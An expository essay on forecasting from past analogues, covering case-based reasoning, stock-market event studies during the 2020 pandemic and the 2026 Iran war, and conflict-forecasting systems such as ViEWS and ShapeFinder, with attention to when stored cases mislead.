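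A system can also store the reasoning that led to a solution, not just the solution, and replay that reasoning on a new problem. Leake explains that a case then applies to more problems, because the same reasoning can lead to a different answer when the facts differ. In *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, Veloso and Carbonell (1993) describe a planner they built this way. They hold that truly novel reasoning needs general problem-solving ability that past behaviour does not constrain, and their system combines that ability with replay.

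HYPO, a program for legal argument by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, uses old cases more modestly, to set out both sides of a dispute rather than give a single answer. It finds the closest precedents for each side, builds an argument from one set and counter-arguments from the other, and can invent hypothetical cases to test how far a precedent stretches. A battle-planning program built this way would show an officer the closest defeat, battle E, next to the closest victory and have him explain why his attack is more like one than the other. In doing so, he might well notice that drones make both comparisons doubtful, which he would have no reason to consider if he saw only a count of four wins out of five.

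### Refusing to answer

The simplest safeguard is a *similarity threshold*, a minimum below which the system gives no forecast. With a threshold of 0.6, the advisor in the battle example would use battles A to D before the officer added the drone field. Afterward, it would use none of them and give no forecast, so the officer would know he needed another method.

The threshold works only if the similarity measure is good. If the officer had made the drone field worth 2 points instead of 10, A and B would have similarities of 0.83 and 0.71, and the other three battles would be below 0.6. The system would forecast from A and B alone. The attacker won both, so the system would still forecast a certain win, based on two battles instead of four, even though the enemy had an unprecedented weapon. A threshold therefore also needs a rule for how many cases must pass it.

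Developers can set the threshold by removing one battle from the library, forecasting it from the others, putting it back and repeating this for every battle. They then sort the results by the similarity of the best match to find the level below which the forecasts are no better than the base rate. The same test gives an estimate of the library's *coverage*, the share of problems the stored cases can solve. If 80 of 100 removed battles have a match above the threshold, coverage is about 80%.

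That figure is too optimistic for a new kind of war. Removing one battle usually leaves others from the same campaign in the library, with the same armies and weapons, so nearly every test problem closely resembles a stored case. A harder test is to remove a whole war, or everything after a given date, and forecast it from what remains. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on cyclones by removing the strongest storms from the training data for every ocean at once.

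A commander who gets no forecast still has to decide, so a system that abstains too often is of little use. If it seldom abstains, it will give confident answers to problems it has no grounds to answer. How readily it should abstain depends on what else the user can rely on. A weather forecaster has a physics model, so a forecast from poor analogues is worth little to her. A commander may have only doctrine, war games and his own judgement, and might reasonably want to see a mediocre precedent as long as the system also shows how low its similarity is.

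A program can now retrieve stored cases and pass them to a language model, which adapts them without the hand-written rules that Leake saw as the bottleneck. If a new feature is well documented in the model's training texts, as drones now are, the model can help even when no battle in the library had that feature. If the feature is missing from the texts too, the model has no more information about it than the library does, but it can still write a fluent adaptation of battle A. The program can reduce this risk by passing on the similarity scores with the cases, and by returning no cases when the best score is too low.

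## Financial event studies and the epidemic of 2020

Economists who study share prices have many more past cases to draw on than military planners do, because stock exchanges record prices every day. They also have a standard method, the *event study*, for measuring the effect of news on a price. According to *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997), the first published event study was perhaps James Dolley's 1933 study of 95 stock splits, in which companies divided each share into several cheaper ones. The price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. Later researchers improved on this approach by removing the part of each price change that came from the market as a whole.

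### How an event study works

The researcher first estimates a share's *normal return*, the percentage change in price to expect if the event had not happened. The usual estimate comes from the *market model*:

normal return = α + β × market's return

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average change on days when the market is flat. The researcher finds both by fitting a straight line to daily returns from before the event, for instance over the previous 120 trading days. The other steps are subtraction and addition:

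abnormal return = actual return − normal return

cumulative abnormal return = sum of the abnormal returns over the days studied

average effect = sum of the cumulative abnormal returns ÷ number of past events

Suppose that a company with an α of 0.1% and a β of 1.5 announces a takeover, and the researcher studies two days.

| Day | Market | Share | Normal return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
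| Announcement | −2.0% | +1.0% | 0.1 + 1.5 × (−2.0) = −2.9% | +3.9% |
| Next day | +1.0% | +2.0% | 0.1 + 1.5 × 1.0 = +1.6% | +0.4% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 4.3%. If two earlier takeovers had cumulative abnormal returns of 2.3% and −0.6%, the average effect of the three is 2.0%.

This average is meaningful only if the events are comparable, no other important news reaches the companies on the same days, and each share's relation to the market stays as it was before the event. The standard calculation of the margin of error also assumes that the periods studied for different companies do not overlap, because shares that react to the same days' news are not independent cases.

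Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, examined what happens when the estimate of normal returns is wrong, as they think it almost certainly is. The error matters little if the period is short and the events fall on unrelated dates, but it matters much more in a volatile market. If a share's true β is 1.5 and the researcher uses 1.3, the abnormal return is off by 0.1 percentage points on a day when the market falls 0.5%, and by 1.2 points when it falls 6%. Such errors also build up over months or years.

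Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu reran a well-known study of what political connections were worth to firms when news came of a new US Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. The market moved by more than 6% on several of the days studied. The original method gave a large effect, but the effect disappeared when they compared the connected firms with a portfolio of other shares built to match those firms' past returns.

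### From measuring to forecasting

Event studies measure the effects of past events. Anyone who uses the average effect as a forecast also has to assume that the next event will work like the past ones.

A precise average can be a poor guide to a single case. MacKinlay studied 600 quarterly profit announcements by 30 large US companies. In 189 of them, profits beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, and the companies' shares had an average abnormal return of 0.97% on the day. The standard error of that average was only 0.104 percentage points, so the effect is beyond reasonable doubt. But with 189 cases, that standard error implies that individual results typically varied by about 1.4 points around the average (0.104 × √189). If they followed a bell curve, shares did worse than normal that day after about a quarter of these announcements.

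Kensho, an American company founded in 2013, turned event studies into an AI product. In *A.I. on the Fast Track* (Schmerken, 2018), its president, Adam Broun, said the software answers the question "what statistically happened when that thing happened before". *Kensho*, a profile on a Harvard website, explains how the program, Warren, worked. A trader typed a question in plain English, such as which Apple supplier's share price rises most when Apple releases a new iPad. Warren identified the companies and events in the question and found the relevant history in Kensho's database of product launches, central bank announcements, political events and other news. It then ran a correlation analysis or an event study and returned charts. This work usually took an analyst two days. Goldman Sachs and the broadcaster CNBC used Warren, and the financial data company S&P Global bought Kensho in 2018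 for $550 million.

Warren in effect measured similarity by category, counting every earlier iPad launch fully and ignoring everything else. This suits events that recur often in much the same form, such as product launches and profit announcements, but it works much less well when nobody can say whether an event belongs with the earlier ones. Broun stressed that the machine makes no judgement, so the trader had to make that decision. Harvard rated the results as a quick preliminary analysis, and staff at some banks told the profile's author that they still had to download data and do the work themselves.

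### The epidemic tables of early 2020

In January 2020 a new coronavirus spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan, share prices began to fall, and analysts looked up what markets had done in earlier epidemics. On 31 January, *Coronavirus fears send markets plunging, erasing the Dow's gains for the year* (Sraders, 2020) reported a count by Dow Jones Market Data of 12 epidemics since 1981. Six months after the start of each, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, was lower in only one case, HIV/AIDS. Randy Frederick of the broker Charles Schwab looked at 16 outbreaks since 1952 and found that, on average, the index fell about 0.5% in the first 30 days and was up more than 2% after 90. He expected the new virus to have a small and fairly short effect.

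*Coronavirus* (Szaflik, 2020), a note for clients of the investment firm Morningstar dated 3 February, used nine outbreaks since 1998 as base rates. Markets had tended to recover within six months, and Szaflik advised investors not to be alarmed. She acknowledged that at that stage her firm had to assume the new outbreak would follow a path similar to that of other recent epidemics.

IHS Markit's *Diagnosing factor performance during epidemics* (2020) has the most detailed figures. It appeared in late March, too late to be a forecast, but it shows what the record of earlier epidemics contained. The table gives the percentage return on a fund that tracks about 1,000 of the largest US companies, counted from the end of the month listed. The average and worst case come from the eight earlier epidemics.

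| Epidemic | Counted from | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | April 2003 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 21.8 |
| Avian flu | June 2006 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 18.3 |
| Dengue fever | September 2006 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Swine flu | April 2009 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 37.4 |
| Cholera | November 2010 | 6.1 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| MERS | May 2013 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 18.6 |
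| Ebola | March 2014 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| Zika | January 2016 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 7.2 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Worst case | | −1.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Covid-19 | December 2019 | 0.1 | −29.1 (to 20 March) | | |

The S&P 500 peaked on 19 February 2020 and fell 34% by 23 March. The table uses fixed periods rather than falls from peak to trough, so the fairer comparison is the fund's loss of 29% by 20 March against an average three-month gain of 7.2%. No weighted average of the eight earlier cases could have given a three-month forecast below +0.5%. The S&P 500 had fallen further before, losing 49% after the dot-com boom, so the 2020 fall was outside the range only of the cases that analysts had classified as epidemics.

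IHS Markit called its work an event study, but its market table subtracts no normal return. This is hard to avoid when an event hits every company at once, because no unaffected market is left for comparison. The Bank for International Settlements' *Covid-19 and SARS* (2020) subtracted the global index from each country's returns. Chinese shares lost more than 5% against that index in about 10 trading days, a loss that took 20 days during SARS. For the first 25 days, US shares performed against the index roughly as they had during SARS. The comparison appeared on 1 March, just after the worst week for US shares since the financial crisis. Subtracting the index removed much of that loss, because shares had fallen globally. The paper acknowledged that fear of the virus might be driving the global index too.

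### Few cases and movable dates

Eight epidemics are too few to rule out a bad outcome. If each epidemic had a 20% chance of leaving share prices lower after three months, eight in a row without a fall would still happen about one time in six (0.8⁸ = 0.17). The longer lists added little evidence, because many of the same recent outbreaks probably appear on all of them. Share prices also rise in most six-month periods, so a count of 11 rises in 12 mainly reflects how markets usually behave.

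Analysts also had to choose when each epidemic began and ended, which Frederick called hard. IHS Markit counted SARS from April 2003 and found a gain of 8.8% in three months. The finance blog Of Dollars And Data instead compared the index with the number of cases and found a fall of about 10% over three months as SARS spread. In the same February post, the blog criticised a Citi study which found that epidemics had cut the S&P 500 by 6% to 13%. Citi's period for the West African Ebola epidemic ended in February 2014, eight months before cases peaked and a month before IHS Markit's began.

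The starting conditions also differed, and Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Market Is Trying to Put a Price on the Coronavirus Outbreak* warned in late January that this made predictions from SARS "perilous". SARS arrived just after the S&P 500 had finished a 49% fall, when shares were ready to recover. When the coronavirus arrived, the index was at a record high and had risen 42% in little more than a year. Investors were paying about 22 times annual profits for shares, up from 16 at the low of December 2018. Swine flu was an even worse match, because the 37% gain in shares associated with it came during the recovery from the 2008 crisis. China's share of the world economy had also grown from 4.2% at the time of SARS to 16.3%, according to IHS Markit.

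A similarity measure that included these differences would have scored SARS and swine flu as poor matches, but the past data still contained no epidemic in which shares fell by a third.

### Lockdowns as a changed mechanism

In *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2020) read next-day newspaper explanations for every daily US stock market move of more than 2.5% since 1900. Before 24 February 2020 there were more than 1,100 such days, and journalists attributed none of them to an infectious disease. Over the next month the market moved that much on 18 of 22 trading days. By the end of April there had been 27 such days, and newspapers attributed 23 or 24 of them to the pandemic or the policy response to it.

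The deadliness of the virus cannot explain the difference. The Spanish flu of 1918–20 killed about 0.5% of the US population, 14 times the share that Covid-19 had killed by late June 2020. The flu pandemics of 1957–58 and 1968 were also deadlier than Covid-19 had been by then, and share prices barely reacted. An analyst who chose comparable pandemics by death toll would therefore have been badly misled. Of Dollars And Data used the Spanish flu as the severe case and found a fall of only about 10%.

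Baker and colleagues considered other explanations. News travels faster now, which might concentrate a market reaction in a few days. But the Dow Jones index rose over most of 1918 and 1919, so there was no large, slow reaction then. Broken supply chains should have hurt US shares as soon as factories in China closed, yet the large moves began only when the virus was spreading in the United States.

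Their preferred explanation is that governments closed businesses and people stayed at home in an economy that depends on face-to-face services. Farming and manufacturing provided 61% of US jobs at the time of the Spanish flu and 10% in 2020. In 1918 most cities closed schools and banned gatherings for about four weeks, but only one of 17 cities in one study closed businesses generally. In 1957 health officials advised against even closing schools. By late March 2020 about 70% of Americans lived in counties that had shut non-essential businesses.

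The evidence for this is good but indirect. Newspaper explanations show what journalists believed, and the steep fall in late February came before any broad US lockdown. Investors may have been anticipating closures, or just a frightened public. Baker and colleagues cite research that voluntary distancing cut activity at least as much as government orders did, and they describe their conclusions as broad-brush. Whether investors were reacting to government orders or public fear, the link between an epidemic and company profits had changed. Analysts had matched Covid-19 to earlier epidemics as a disease, but the damage to profits came mainly from how governments and the public responded to it.

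Some writers saw before the crash how the epidemic could hurt the economy, but still didn't forecast a crash. Bloomberg Businessweek pointed out that much of the past decade's job growth had been in face-to-face work such as shops and restaurants, which fear of the virus could empty, but it considered forced quarantines like China's unlikely in the United States or Europe. Of Dollars And Data expected higher economic costs than in past epidemics because of stronger preventive measures, yet concluded from history that the market fall would be small and temporary. Neither had a way to quantify these new effects, so both still based their forecasts on past epidemics.

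### The recovery and who could wait for it

Someone who had relied on the tables could argue that they were right in the end. Smith's *Iran Escalation*, an analysis by the US brokerage LPL, reports that the S&P 500 was down 23.1% three months after 3 January 2020, down 4.2% after six months and up 14.4% after twelve. The twelve-month gain is well within the range for the earlier epidemics and not far below their average.

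The six-month figure depends on the start date. Six months after 3 January the index was lower, which would make this the second exception in the Dow Jones count. Six months after 31 January, when Sraders's article appeared, it was about 1% higher. From either date, an investor who bought shares and could hold them for a year did well by ignoring the virus.

For anyone who had to act before prices recovered, the path of prices mattered more than where they ended. Suppose an investor held $200,000 of shares in February, half of it bought with borrowed money. After a 34% fall the shares were worth $132,000, which left $32,000 after the debt, or 24% of the shares' value. US rules set a minimum of 25%, below which the broker demands more cash or sells the shares. An investor who couldn't pay lost about two-thirds of the original stake and missed the recovery. The path also mattered, though less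 drastically, to a retiree who had to sell shares for living expenses in March or a company that needed to raise money that month.

The recovery also had causes that the tables did not cover. The S&P 500 rose 30% from its low by the end of April, and Baker and colleagues report that by then markets were also reacting to news of government spending and central bank action. Markets had not had a comparable fall to recover from after earlier epidemics. The twelve-month forecast was therefore about right largely because of government and central bank support that had no counterpart in its library.

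### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and within days brokers published tables of earlier wars and crises. Smith's table covered 26 events since Pearl Harbor. Bogdanova (2026), at the bank RBC, covered 20 conflicts in *Then and now*. Adinolfi, in *U.S. stocks are faring worse than during past geopolitical shocks*, describes a Deutsche Bank table as a playbook for investors who expected a short war. According to Finviz, Ruchir Sharma of Rockefeller International gave similar figures on television but said the usual pattern did not apply this time, in a market already under stress.

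| Source | Typical fall in the S&P 500 | Typical time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 4.4% (average) | 39 days |
| Bogdanova | 6% (average) | 28 days, in 19 of 20 cases |
| Deutsche Bank, in Adinolfi | 6.1% (median) | 109 days |
| Sharma, in Finviz | about 4% | about a month |
| Outcome in 2026 | 9.1% | within 46 days |

Chase (2026) put the decline at 9.1%, and Reuters' *S&P 500 closes at fresh record* (2026) reported that the index had recovered all its losses by 15 April. The fall was deeper than any of the four typical figures, but the recovery took about as long as Smith's average suggested. Sharma was right that a month would not be enough, though the index was back at a record about two weeks after that. The tables were quite a good guide here, probably because the mechanism was old. Prices fall on fear of a wider war and lost oil supplies, and rise again when the fear eases.

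A different choice of analogues gave a more pessimistic forecast. Goldman Sachs compared the war with four severe oil supply shocks, and Cingari (2026), in *Could The Iran War Trigger An S&P 500 Bear Market?*, concluded in mid-March from the bank's figures that the fall in stocks might be only beginning. An attack on Iran belongs in both categories, and an investor could not tell from the price record which one to use.

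Smith's tables also show how easily an unrelated event gets into an analogue. In his table of immediate reactions, the S&P 500 lost 0.7% after the US airstrike that killed an Iranian general on 3 January 2020, and recovered in five days. His table of longer periods lists a three-month loss of 23.1% for the same airstrike, but the pandemic caused that loss. Including that row moves his three-month average for shocks near a recession from −4.5% to −5.9%. Some rows cover almost the same period, such as the Yom Kippur War and the oil embargo of October 1973, which began ten days apart, so they add cases without adding much evidence.

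His main conclusion is that shares gain 9.8% on average in the year after a shock if no recession is near, and lose 9.8% if one is. A forecaster can use this only if they know whether a recession is near. His table counts the January 2020 airstrike as near a recession, but the pandemic caused that recession, and almost nobody could have foreseen it on the day of the airstrike.

The outcome of a more recent sell-off is still unknown. On 20 November 2026, a fall in the shares of AI companies pulled the S&P 500 down 3.7%, according to AP's *S&P 500 suffers longest losing streak since the pandemic* (2026), and left it more than 10% below its October peak. *The Stock Market Just Had Its Worst Week in 19 Months* (Phillips, 2026) found only eight worse weeks in 27 years. After six of them, the market fell at least another 17% within a year, but after five of the eight it was higher a year later.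 Several of those weeks probably belong to the same crisis, which would leave fewer than eight independent cases.

### Programs that learn from news events

Language models can now help decide which past events are alike. *Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability* (Li, Qiao and Zheng, 2025) used one to reduce the events in newspaper articles to a subject, an action and an object. The model also gave each subject and object a standard identifier, so that "Donald Trump" and "President Trump" count as the same person. A neural network then learned how such events had affected different kinds of company, since the same election result can, for example, help oil companies and hurt clean-energy ones. In tests on later data, a portfolio based on the network's daily predictions returned 10.9% a year, well above the returns from methods that score an article's tone or convert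 its whole text into numbers.

What this system learned from past events is spread through its network. It doesn't search for the most similar past episode and show it to the user, as an analogue table does, but the researchers can calculate which of today's events most influenced a prediction. A forecasting agent that counts how often a price rose over earlier 30-day stretches does retrieve past episodes, but it matches only on prices, so an epidemic would not change which stretches it counts.

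The network of Li and colleagues would at least have news of an epidemic as input. But its test measured how well it ranked companies against each other, averaged over many ordinary days, whereas a forecaster in February 2020 needed to know how far all of them would fall together. The training data would have held many reports of viruses and factory closures, but none of a government closing most of a country's shops and restaurants to stop a disease. The network would have had to estimate that effect from events with other causes, and the test results do not show how well it would have done so.

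## Forecasting wars from the course of earlier wars

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden has counts of deaths from organised violence around the world since 1989, compiled largely from news reports. Forecasters can use these counts to compare whole wars by how many people died each month, whereas Battle Planner compared single battles on features that experts had picked.

The best-known system that forecasts wars from earlier ones is ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). It publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead and combines many models of past violence, economics and politics, some with hundreds of variables. In 2020 its team invited other researchers to compete at forecasting *changes* in the number of deaths. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022)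 explains that forecasters had become much better at predicting that a war would continue but still struggled to predict when violence would rise or fall. In a later round, in 2023–24, the team asked for probabilities instead of single numbers.

### Matching the shape of a war

*A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting* describes the method Thomas Chadefaux entered in the 2020 competition. The method compared a country's recent death counts with every past sequence and averaged what followed each one, giving more weight to closer matches. Its squared error was lower than the competition benchmark's, but its forecasts were mostly flat because thousands of poor matches with small weights together outweighed the few good ones.

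In 2025 Chadefaux, Thomas Schincariol and Hannah Frank published a successor, ShapeFinder, in the *Journal of Peace Research*. Schincariol reprints the paper and discusses its limits in his doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Instability* (2026).

1. Take a country's monthly deaths in conflicts involving a government over the last ten months.
2. Rescale them so that the lowest month is 0 and the highest is 1.
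3. Compare the result with every stretch of 8 to 12 months in the library, which holds all countries' records since 1989, rescaled in the same way.
4. Keep the stretches within a distance of 0.1. If there are fewer than five, raise the limit by 0.1 at a time until there are enough.
5. Sort what followed those stretches over the next 12 months into groups with similar courses. The forecast is the average of the largest group.

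The similarity measure in step 3 is *dynamic time warping*, which can match wars that move at different speeds. An invented example with six months of deaths shows how it works.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present war, deaths | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Present war, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Past war, deaths | 100 | 200 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
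| Past war, rescaled | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The month-by-month squared differences between the rescaled numbers add up to 0.94, so the distance is √0.94 = 0.97. Most of this distance arises because the past war peaked a month earlier. Dynamic time warping can pair one month with several in the other war, as long as the months stay in order. It pairs the present war's months 1 and 2 with the past war's month 1, then 3 with 2, 4 with 3, 5 with 4, and 6 with both 5 and 6. Only one pair differs, 0.5 against 0.75, so the distance is √0.0625 = 0.25. This past war would become an analogue once the limit reached 0.3.

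To find the cheapest pairing, the program fills in a grid with one cell for each pair of months:

cost(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + the smallest of cost(i−1, j), cost(i, j−1) and cost(i−1, j−1)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the rescaled values in month i of one war and month j of the other. The distance is the square root of the last cell.

The program then converts what followed in the past war back to the present war's scale. If the past war went on to 900 deaths in a month, that is 2 on its rescaled range, or 10 + 2 × 40 = 90 deaths in the present war. The forecast can therefore exceed anything in the country's own record. But rescaling also makes a war alternating between 0 and 1,000 deaths a month a perfect match for one alternating between 0 and 1. Schincariol thinks such matches are rare in practice, because very deadly wars usually build up gradually.

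### The test against ViEWS

The team forecast each month of 2022 and 2023 using data up to the end of the previous year. They compared ShapeFinder with ViEWS and two simple baselines, one that always forecast zero deaths and one that forecast a continuation of recent months.

Zero is hard to beat on squared error, since most countries have no conflict deaths in most months. Judged by that score alone, ViEWS was not significantly better than always forecasting zero. The team therefore added a score for how well a forecast tracks changes from one month to the next. For each change it is roughly

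score = e^(−5 × relative error of the forecast change)

If deaths rise by 100 and the forecast was a rise of 90, the relative error is 0.1 and the score is 0.61. A forecast of no change scores 0.007. A change that is forecast one month early or late gets half credit.

ViEWS had the lower squared error, and ShapeFinder tracked changes better. A combination of the two beat each of them on both scores. It used ShapeFinder when the pattern had occurred more than three times, at least half of the outcomes that followed fell in the largest group, and the country's death toll was not already very high. These conditions held for about two-thirds of the forecasts, and the combination used ViEWS for the rest. This rule resembles the similarity threshold in case-based reasoning, with a second method to fall back on. The evidence covers only two years and apparently 74 cases, though Schincariol reports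 that live monthly forecasts since then have also performed well.

Two further checks suggest that the shapes contain real information. Replacing the matched sequences with random ones clearly increased the error. Using only the closest one, three or five matches was also worse than grouping, probably because a single unusual war then had too much influence.

ShapeFinder gained most in long wars with several rises and falls, such as those in India, Colombia and the Philippines. It did worst where a single spike in deaths interrupted months with none, as in Spain and Papua New Guinea, and often forecast far too many deaths there.

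The worst overestimate the paper lists is for Afghanistan, based on deaths in 2021. The team attributes it to matching wars of different sizes, since 57% of Afghanistan's analogues were less deadly. Another likely reason is that the Taliban took Kabul that August. In many wars, a sudden drop in deaths is a lull before more fighting, but here deaths fell because the insurgents had won and become the government. Death counts alone could not show that difference.

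Errors in the library can also create false patterns. An earlier version of the UCDP data recorded 30,000 deaths in Ethiopia on a single day, although they had occurred over five months. After rescaling, that error would have produced a huge spike and made the surrounding months look flat.

### The first outbreak in a peaceful country

If a country has had no deaths in ten months, ShapeFinder forecasts zero for the next year. That was right for 86% of such cases in the test. Matching on deaths cannot distinguish Switzerland from a country on the edge of civil war if neither has had any deaths in those ten months.

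Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, counted any month with a conflict death as conflict and found 2,112 outbreaks. Almost 90% of them came within two years of the last one. Just after a conflict stops, the chance that it resumes the next month is close to 40%, but after ten years of peace the monthly risk is only about 0.2%. They call forecasting an outbreak in a country that has been at peace that long the *hard problem*.

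Mueller and Rauh also used more than four million newspaper and news agency articles. A program sorted the words into 30 topics, such as terror, trade and elections, and calculated each topic's monthly share of the news about each country. A second program, which averages the results of 400 decision trees, learned how these shares and the time since earlier violence related to outbreaks. They tested it on every month from 2005 to August 2020, using only earlier data each time.

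They scored it by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case ending in an outbreak received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case that stayed peaceful. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used | AUC, all cases | AUC, after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
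| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Past violence ranks countries by risk very well overall, but it does no better than chance in the hard cases, where a country has been peaceful. News text works in both easy and hard cases because newspapers report tension before anyone has died. Before a hard outbreak, terror took up almost twice its usual share of the news, while topics such as trade and the economy shrank. A forecaster can use the text to match a peaceful country with others that were peaceful but tense, which isn't possible with only a record of zero deaths.

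An AUC of 0.79 still leaves many false alarms. Suppose a warning system flags half of all hard outbreaks and 10% of the months with no outbreak. Of 10,000 peaceful months, about 20 would be followed by an outbreak. The system would flag 10 of those and nearly 1,000 other months, so about one warning in 100 would be right.

Individual cases show how hard these errors are to judge. Mueller and Rauh's model raised Lesotho's risk around an apparent coup attempt in 2014, which counts as a false alarm because UCDP recorded no outbreak. The model missed the outbreak that UCDP recorded in Belarus in August 2020.

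### Ukraine before February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was a different problem, because Ukraine's army had been fighting Russian-backed separatists in the eastern Donbas region since 2014. Any system based on recent violence would have rated more deaths there as likely, and that forecast would have counted as correct when Russia invaded. But the system would have given much the same rating in the years when the fighting stayed small.

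The main published systems gave no probability for the invasion of Ukraine. ViEWS published forecasts for Africa and, in a separate version from 2021, the Middle East. Mueller and Rauh's website, conflictforecast.org, covered Ukraine, but *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) states that it does not forecast invasions of one country by another. PRIO researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) described work on a model of where violence would break out within Mali and Ukraine, not whether a neighbour would invade. *Catching the Trigger*, from the Dutch research institute HCSS, noted that the field's successes had not included wars between states.

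Part of the trouble was how researchers had classified past cases. *Why the Ukraine War Caught Europe by Surprise* (Datawar, 2022) reports that PRIO's dataset coded Russia's 2008 intervention in Georgia as a civil war between Georgia and South Ossetia. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research classed the Russia-Ukraine dispute as non-violent, at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. A forecaster looking for earlier Russian invasions of neighbours would have missed Georgia, one of the closest analogues, because it was labelled a civil war.

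Some people did better than the statistical systems. In *Ukraine Conflict*, the forecasting site Metaculus combined its users' estimates of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022.

| Date | Probability of invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| Final days | 89% | 0.01 |

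Many specialists still doubted that Russia would invade. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* finds that they mostly reasoned from the enormous costs to Russia and its government, and paid too little attention to the government's growing willingness to take risks. Intelligence agencies in Washington and London had direct evidence of the Kremlin's plans. The Taipei Times (2026), drawing on more than 100 interviews, reports that these agencies foresaw the invasion but wrongly assumed a swift Russian takeover, while European services refused to believe it was coming.

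Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a changed mechanism for a system that matched only on monthly deaths, but a new combination for an analyst who could see the troops on the border. The Donbas war killed at most a few dozen soldiers and civilians a month in 2021, and there was no sign in those figures that Moscow had decided on a different war. Russia had used force against neighbours before, and other countries had launched large invasions, but nothing like this had happened in Europe since 1945. A system that measured troop movements as well as deaths would have had a warning.

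The forecasts of a quick Russian victory failed for another reason. They relied on numbers that left out morale and other human factors, which are much harder to count. Datawar reports that Ukraine spent about €6 billion a year on its armed forces and Russia about ten times as much. A US Marine Corps general said in March 2022 that computer models and war games would have forecast a Ukrainian rout within three or four days.

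News text may have contained some earlier signals. The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023) reports that conflictforecast.org's data show a surge in Russian discussion of conflict several months before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and unusually high levels about two months before the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in 2023. People picked out both examples afterwards, so they are weak evidence without a count of similar surges that were not followed by conflict.

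### The forecast for 2026

A more recent forecast also predicted the most deaths in places that already had armed conflicts. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* reports that ViEWS, which by then covered the whole world, predicted the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February, was not on the list.

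This does not make the forecast wrong, because the list ranks expected deaths and gives no probability of a new war in Iran, and the five conflicts may still prove the deadliest of the year. But a reader who used it to predict where the next war would start would have looked in the wrong places. Iran's recent record also included a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, a brief spike of the kind that ShapeFinder handles badly.

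### Bad luck or a bad library

Forecasters can fairly reply that a low probability is not a mistake just because the event happens. At Mueller and Rauh's rate of 0.2% a month, 100 countries with a decade of peace behind them should have two or three outbreaks a year in total. A system that rated each of those countries at 0.2% would be correct on average, even though it would have given a low probability to every outbreak that occurred.

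Some wars may be impossible to forecast by any method. Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asks whether forecasts fail because of their models and data, which can improve, or because some part of war will always be unpredictable. Schincariol gives the example of President Laurent Kabila of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who set off a war in 1998 by turning on Rwanda and Uganda, which had helped him take power. Forecasting that choice would have required knowing almost everything that influenced his thinking.

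A low probability can still justify action. Mueller and Rauh assume, for illustration, that an outbreak costs $100 billion, that a month of prevention costs $1 billion, and that prevention works one time in four. Prevention is then worth paying for when

risk × 0.25 × $100 billion > $1 billion

which means a risk above 4%. With their model's actual forecasts, the best threshold was 4.7%. If prevention works only one time in 20, the risk has to exceed 20%. Few countries with ten years of peace come near either figure, so for them the value of a forecast depends on whether it can raise the risk of the right country at least twentyfold.

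Counting outbreaks across many forecasts is the most direct way to tell whether a system's misses come from bad luck or from a poor set of past cases. If a system gives 1,000 peaceful country-months a risk of 0.5% each, and those forecasts are right, about five outbreaks should follow, and 12 or more would happen by chance about once in 200 times. This calculation assumes that outbreaks are independent, but they often are not. The Arab uprisings of 2011 spread from one country to the next, and a single wave like that can make accurate forecasts seem to understate the risk.

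The evidence against a library is stronger when information available at the time would have given better forecasts. In the hard cases, forecasts based on past violence had an AUC of 0.53, while forecasts based on news text had an AUC of 0.79 for the same countries and months. News text would therefore have helped predict many of the missed outbreaks. Similarly, Metaculus users had put the probability of an invasion of Ukraine above 50% five weeks before it began.

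If many different kinds of information fail to improve a forecast, the remaining errors may reflect a real limit on prediction. Mueller and Rauh added political institutions, child mortality, conflicts in neighbouring countries and the prices of 60 commodities to their model without consistently improving its forecasts. Their result is some evidence of a limit, but most of those measures change slowly, and none would show an army assembling at a border within a few months.

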